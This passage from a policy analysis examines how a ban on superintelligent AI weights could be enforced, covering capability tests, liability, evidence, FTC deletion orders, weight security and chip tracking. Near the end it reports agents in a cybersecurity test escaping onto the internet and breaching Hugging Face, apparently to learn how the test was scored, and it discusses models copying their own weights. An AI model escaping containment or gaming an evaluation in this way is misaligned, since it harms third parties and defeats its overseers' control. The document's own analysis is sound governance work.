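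MIRI's approach therefore depends on keeping the permitted weights too weak for any tool to make them dangerous. Barnett says people could keep running existing models because these are not catastrophically dangerous, but that governments would have to monitor inference if someone created a model that was. A limit based on that judgement has to be revised as tools improve, just as a compute limit has to be revised as training methods improve.

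The exclusion does not cover test-time training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights while the model works on a task. MIRI's draft would count this as training, subject to its limits on further training, but the amounts are usually too small for the limits to stop it.

### Lawful on Monday, banned on Tuesday

Suppose Schedule 1 sets the level at 85% on some test, and a university keeps a copy of a model that scores 30% with the best tools available. Then a stranger publishes a free program with which the same weights score 100%. The university has done nothing, and its file has not changed. The specimen clause bans weights if the model that uses them "can reach" the scheduled level. Are the university's weights now banned?

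If "can reach" includes tools that nobody has invented yet, the weights were already banned on Monday, and had been since training ended, though neither the university nor an inspector could have known. If it covers only existing tools, the weights became illegal on Tuesday because of something a stranger did. The second reading is more workable, but under it a file's legality can still change overnight without the holder's knowledge.

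The specimen's rules on knowledge protect the university at first, since it has not ignored an obvious risk and has 24 hours to report once it finds out. But it is hard to say when the university has found out. A researcher there might read on Wednesday that the program worked with a different model of similar size. A prosecutor could argue that the risk was now obvious, and a cautious university lawyer would have to advise reporting every capable model after every such announcement.

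The developer is more exposed, because a company that knows how much tools improved earlier models can hardly claim that a further gain surprised it. If a jury accepted that argument, almost any strong model would carry an "obvious risk" of reaching the scheduled level with some future tool, and the knowledge requirement would no longer protect anyone.

People need to be able to find out what the criminal law forbids. The ban on retroactive criminal laws would not clearly help the university, because the facts have changed but the statute has not. The vagueness argument is stronger. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed a hundred legal definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found most of them inapplicable, vague or overinclusive. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a cheap calculator. Those definitions mostly fail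 because their drafters misunderstood the technology. "Can reach" would be uncertain even if its drafters understood the technology perfectly, because its meaning depends on future inventions.

The best remedy is to leave time between the finding and the offence. The inspectorate would publish a dated list of the tools and budgets for its tests. When a model reached the scheduled level, the inspectorate would publish a notice naming the weights, the tools and the score. Possessing the weights would become an offence a set number of days later, and until then holders could hand them in or apply for permission to keep them. Drug law works similarly when a government bans a substance that people already own.

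Under this arrangement the capability test becomes a reason for listing weights by name and no longer makes anyone a criminal by itself. It also supplies the published criteria whose absence was the main weakness of listing by name. The drawback is that anyone could combine the program with the weights in the days between the stranger's publication and the notice. The inspectorate would therefore need the power to issue a temporary order, as soon as it had credible evidence, forbidding people to copy the weights or run them with the new tool. The university could keep its file in the meantime but could not use it.

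### Who would be liable

The stranger who published the program has made nothing that the specimen clause forbids, because the program contains no weights. ControlAI's UK draft would apply to the stranger only if publishing the program facilitated the development of a superintelligent system and the stranger intended this or was reckless about it. Someone who releases a general-purpose memory manager would rarely meet that test, but someone who tunes a program to one restricted model and advertises the result might.

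The developer usually knows the weights better than anyone else, so it makes sense to require it to keep retesting its models and reporting the results, with penalties for failing to do so. But it could not have trained the model with a tool that did not yet exist, so convicting it of creating banned weights because of a later invention would be unfair unless its own tests had already shown the danger.

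The person who attaches the program to the weights and runs them is the easiest to blame, because that person knows about both. In the Chinese AlienChat case, the court similarly held the application's developers responsible, not the underlying model. This reasoning is harder to apply when no single person controls the whole arrangement. Weitzel notes that an application can consist of several programs with different owners. One company might run the weights, another supply the scaffolding, and a customer provide the instructions.

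Companies in that position can each say that their own part is harmless. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

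The specimen clause settles part of the question, because it defines whoever controls the computer as the one running the weights. A customer who connects a new program to a model through a paid online service does not control the computer, so the company hosting the model is running it. If the weights were under a temporary order, the host would have to look for customers using the new tool and cut them off, or shut the model down for everyone.

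## Finding, guarding and destroying copies

Convicting a developer, cloud host or thief does not get rid of the weights. To do that, the authorities have to learn that banned weights exist, find every copy, keep one as evidence, seize and destroy the rest, and establish that no others survive. The proposed bans and existing American practice offer tools for most of these steps, but nobody has a reliable method for the last one.

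### Learning that banned weights exist

In the example, the inspectorate would probably learn of the sixty-day training run from the cloud host or an employee. ControlAI's UK draft would require the largest hosts to report regularly to the Home Secretary on their total computing capacity and any customer whose share exceeds a set proportion. A customer with 50,000 chips would stand out. Employees could report anonymously and would have immunity if they acted in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Retaliating against them would be a crime. An offender who informed on someone else before coming under investigation would face reduced liability.

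MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would give inspectors earlier notice by requiring governments to report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, along with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agreement's technical body could then ask for checkpoints, so it would know about a set of weights long before their training reached the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

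The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill on testing advanced AI that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require developers to give the energy secretary their model weights, training data and code on request. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million a day. A company might pay that penalty, which comes to at least $365 million a year, to keep a very valuable model to itself.

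The bill has no rules on how the department should guard the weights, although each file it received would be another copy that could be stolen. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the training facility, but its provision for handing over checkpoints could create the same risk. A government copy would still let inspectors retest the model when better tools appeared, even if the developer had deleted its own copy.

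### Locating the copies

Ordinary training produces many copies of the weights. As Barnett explains, developers run many instances on different chips and save checkpoints throughout. In the sixty-day run, checkpoints 24 to 60 all exceed the compute limit, so the company has 37 banned files. One backup of each brings the total to 74 files and 148 terabytes, not counting the copies that serve customers or that engineers made for experiments.

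If inspectors find each of N copies with probability q, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all of them is

qᴺ

If a search had an independent 99% chance of finding each file, it would find all 74 only 48% of the time. In practice the chances are linked, since one good storage log could reveal every file. But a log would not help find a copy that someone had hidden on purpose.

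Under section 25 of the UK draft, the Home Secretary can authorise a challenge inspection if the person to be inspected has monitoring duties under the Act, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect someone of developing ASI or automating AI research. The inspector can enter premises, examine equipment and copy data. The power does not cover private homes, where someone might well keep a portable drive. Suspicion of running an ASI system, a separate offence, does not by itself justify an inspection. Police could still apply for an ordinary search warrant in either case.

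The draft's offences apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, and British inspectors could not enter a data centre in Frankfurt without German help. MIRI's draft treaty allows challenge inspections on other parties' territory, but they need approval from its Executive Council, where either the United States or China could block them.

### Keeping the evidence

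A suspect who learns of an investigation may delete the weights, which removes those copies but also destroys the best evidence of what they were. The UK draft therefore lets the Home Secretary issue a preservation notice, which orders someone to keep specified data or equipment unaltered. Ignoring the notice carries up to two years in prison, while developing ASI carries up to life. A guilty developer would therefore gain from wiping the disks unless prosecutors also charged it with perverting the course of justice, which also carries up to life.

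A preservation notice leaves dangerous weights with the suspect, so the Home Secretary would have to combine it with a suspension notice, which can order a person to stop a specified activity such as copying or running the files.

The specimen clause allows the inspectorate to hold the evidence itself. The inspectorate could record the hash of checkpoint 24, encrypt one copy, keep half of the key and give the other half to the court. Destroying the key after the trial would make that copy unreadable, provided nobody had kept a decrypted version. Investigators would also need the chip logs and dated training records, since neither the file nor an ancestry test can prove how much compute the training used.

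Current AI law gives little guidance on handling copies of model weights. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none fully specified what the authorities or the operator must preserve.

### Forfeiture and destruction

After a conviction under the UK draft, the court must order the forfeiture of every relevant "development or deployment artefact", including the weights, and then its destruction unless investigators or prosecutors still need it.

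The definition also covers hardware, so a literal reading would require a court to destroy the 50,000 chips in the sixty-day example, worth about $1.6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, even though they belong to the cloud host. The draft has no exception for innocent owners. A real statute should treat weights and chips differently, since destroying one copy of the weights costs almost nothing and an inspector can make the chips safe by erasing them.

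Forfeiture also comes late, because the court can order it only after a conviction. In the meantime, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security. The direction can require any necessary and proportionate step for up to six months, whether or not anyone has broken the law. This power seems wide enough to include deletion, but a company would argue that a temporary order cannot justify a permanent loss.

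Under the American bill, one agency would supervise both the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands. The summary by Sanders and Casar gives no procedure for either task. Developers usually remove a capability by training the weights further, which produces a new file and leaves the old one intact. *ZK-APEX*, a 2025 paper on making models forget data, describes how a model's owner can prove cryptographically that it made the agreed changes correctly, without revealing the weights. The proof does not show that the owner erased the earlier version.

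### What the FTC's deletion orders required

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models since 2019, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had misused Facebook users' data. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. Under this wording, it does not matter how much of a model came from the forbidden source.

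| Company | Year | Models to delete | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Those developed with app users' biometric data, within 90 days | Sworn statement, then a sworn report after a year |
| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | Those developed with children's data, within 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Those developed with its facial recognition images, including models held by others | Yearly certificate from the chief executive |
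| Clarifai | 2026 | None ordered | Voluntary statement to a congresswoman's office |

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* let it keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then swear within 30 days of that duty ending that it had destroyed the material. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff who agreed to talk. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022.

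WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-management programme that collected children's data without proper parental consent. A federal court approved a settlement of the case on 3 March 2022, the FTC announced. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes a deletion clause with the same deadline and sworn-statement requirement as Everalbum's.

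Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, was ordered to tell other companies to delete the images and algorithms they held. According to the FTC, the order could take effect only after a bankruptcy court and others approved it. Bankruptcy would matter for the American ban bill too, because its "corporate death penalty" could leave weights with liquidators or creditors. Everalbum's order dealt with this problem by also binding the company's successors.

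The remedy has since lost favour. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as among "the more extreme measures". On the same day, the FTC settled with OkCupid, a dating site that had given nearly three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

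In April, twelve years after receiving the OkCupid user photos, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted them. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), it then told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody knows whether models derived from the photos survive elsewhere.

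In all these cases, the public evidence of deletion is the company's own statement. This may be enough for an ordinary business that fears a perjury charge and can train a lawful replacement. It is much weaker evidence under a superintelligence ban, because a hidden copy could be worth more to its owner than the company itself.

### Proving that nothing is left

A rival government would be even less likely to accept a sworn statement. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and warns that even an honest developer might be unable to prove that every copy was gone. Tamper-proof training logs would not be enough, because attackers can sometimes recover weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and a developer with access to the hardware could do this more easily than an outsider.

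Barnett's fallback is to monitor what the developer runs and watch for anyone moving the weights, accepting that a copy may already exist elsewhere. This is useful because a hidden copy can do nothing until someone loads it onto chips. A ban on possession therefore also needs a way to detect use, which means monitoring at least some of the world's computing hardware.

### What developers can protect against

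RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought developers would need years of work and help from national security agencies to reach the highest.

When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its published goal was more limited. The standard was meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Enforcing a superintelligence ban would require protection against both, since employees would have the easiest access to banned weights and governments the strongest motive to steal them.

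Anthropic's measures included limits on how fast data could leave its systems, an approach the 2025 export rule also used. Compression weakens these limits, as Brown and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper cited by Barnett, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If a two-terabyte file would take six months to leak, a thief who could shrink it to a tenth of its size would need about 18 days at the same rate.

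Developers may also be slow to notice what is leaving their own networks. Perez writes that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI needed another four days to work out that the agents were its own. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, so this was not a theft of weights. But in four days, a 10-gigabit connection could send a two-terabyte file about 200 times.

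Future models might copy their own weights to other servers. Barnett cites a 2025 RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics. Even these measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Publishing weights has much the same result as having them stolen, except that thousands of people can have the file within hours. Barnett thinks that if a developer shares weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

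Developers often publish models under licences they cannot withdraw. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) says it is unknown how the FTC would treat a company ordered to delete a model it had already released openly. A statute could override the licence, order websites to remove the file and make it a crime to keep a copy. That would make the weights harder to find and discourage businesses from using them, but it would not erase the files on private disks. Thousands of people who downloaded the file legally could also be prosecuted for keeping it.

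The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release reportedly leaves out open-weight models, as the 2025 export rule did. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. One is that anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, which would make reviewing them fairly pointless. The other is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open-weight models to compete with China.

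MIRI concedes that nobody can stop people from using powerful models that developers have already released, so its draft limits only further training of them.

### Chips are easier to police

| | Weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1 terabyte for the top open models, which fits on a portable drive | 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts of power |
| Cost of another one | Almost nothing | About $31,000 for an H100 in 2025 |
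| Who can make another | Anyone with a copy | A few factories |
| How inspectors find them | Logs, informants or a search of the disk | Sales records, power use, satellites and inspections |
| Effect of destroying one | Other copies still work | The world has less computing power |

The supply chain for advanced chips depends on unusually few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could track each new chip from the factory or, as a last resort, stop production. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Weights can't be controlled this way, because anyone who has a file can copy it.

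That search would still be difficult. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China, and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. A hundred thousand missing chips would be enough for a very large training run.

MIRI's draft would give governments 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. They would register the chips, with serial numbers where available, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, and salvaging their parts would require permission. An inspector can check a certificate of destruction against the remaining chips, but a certificate that a weight file was deleted doesn't rule out copies that the owner never declared.

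Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous training instead of waiting to confiscate the models it produces. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who might run it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

A ban on weights could use the same chip register. Inspectors could first look for banned weights in declared facilities, and treat an undeclared cluster as a reason to search its disks. Banning the weights themselves would still be useful when the chips were legal, for example when a thief rented ordinary cloud servers to run a stolen model.

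### How long the frontier stays in a few hands

Defenders of a weight-based ban can argue that it need not control every file. A few companies own the most capable closed models and have strong commercial reasons to guard them, and a thief would need expensive hardware to run them. By concentrating on those companies and large data centres, the authorities could protect the weights that matter most without searching private computers.

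The number of holders supports this argument for now, but hardware is already less of an obstacle. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the weights of the top open models.

A ten-trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits would need at least 125 H100s, well above MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. Hardware limits would therefore protect the largest models longer than smaller ones, although a criminal group could buy 125 chips for only about $4 million. Distillation could also pass a dangerous ability to a smaller model.

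Falling training costs will also increase the number of holders. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a training run that now takes 100,000 H100s 29 days would take the same chips about 20 hours in two years. Many more companies could then afford to train their own version without stealing the weights.

Close control of weights with a given ability ends when someone publishes such weights or enough developers can train their own. If a model with that ability also fits on 16 H100s, monitoring large data centres will not stop people from running it. A government that wants to rely on weights being scarce therefore has to set its training limit while they are still scarce, and keep lowering it as training gets cheaper.
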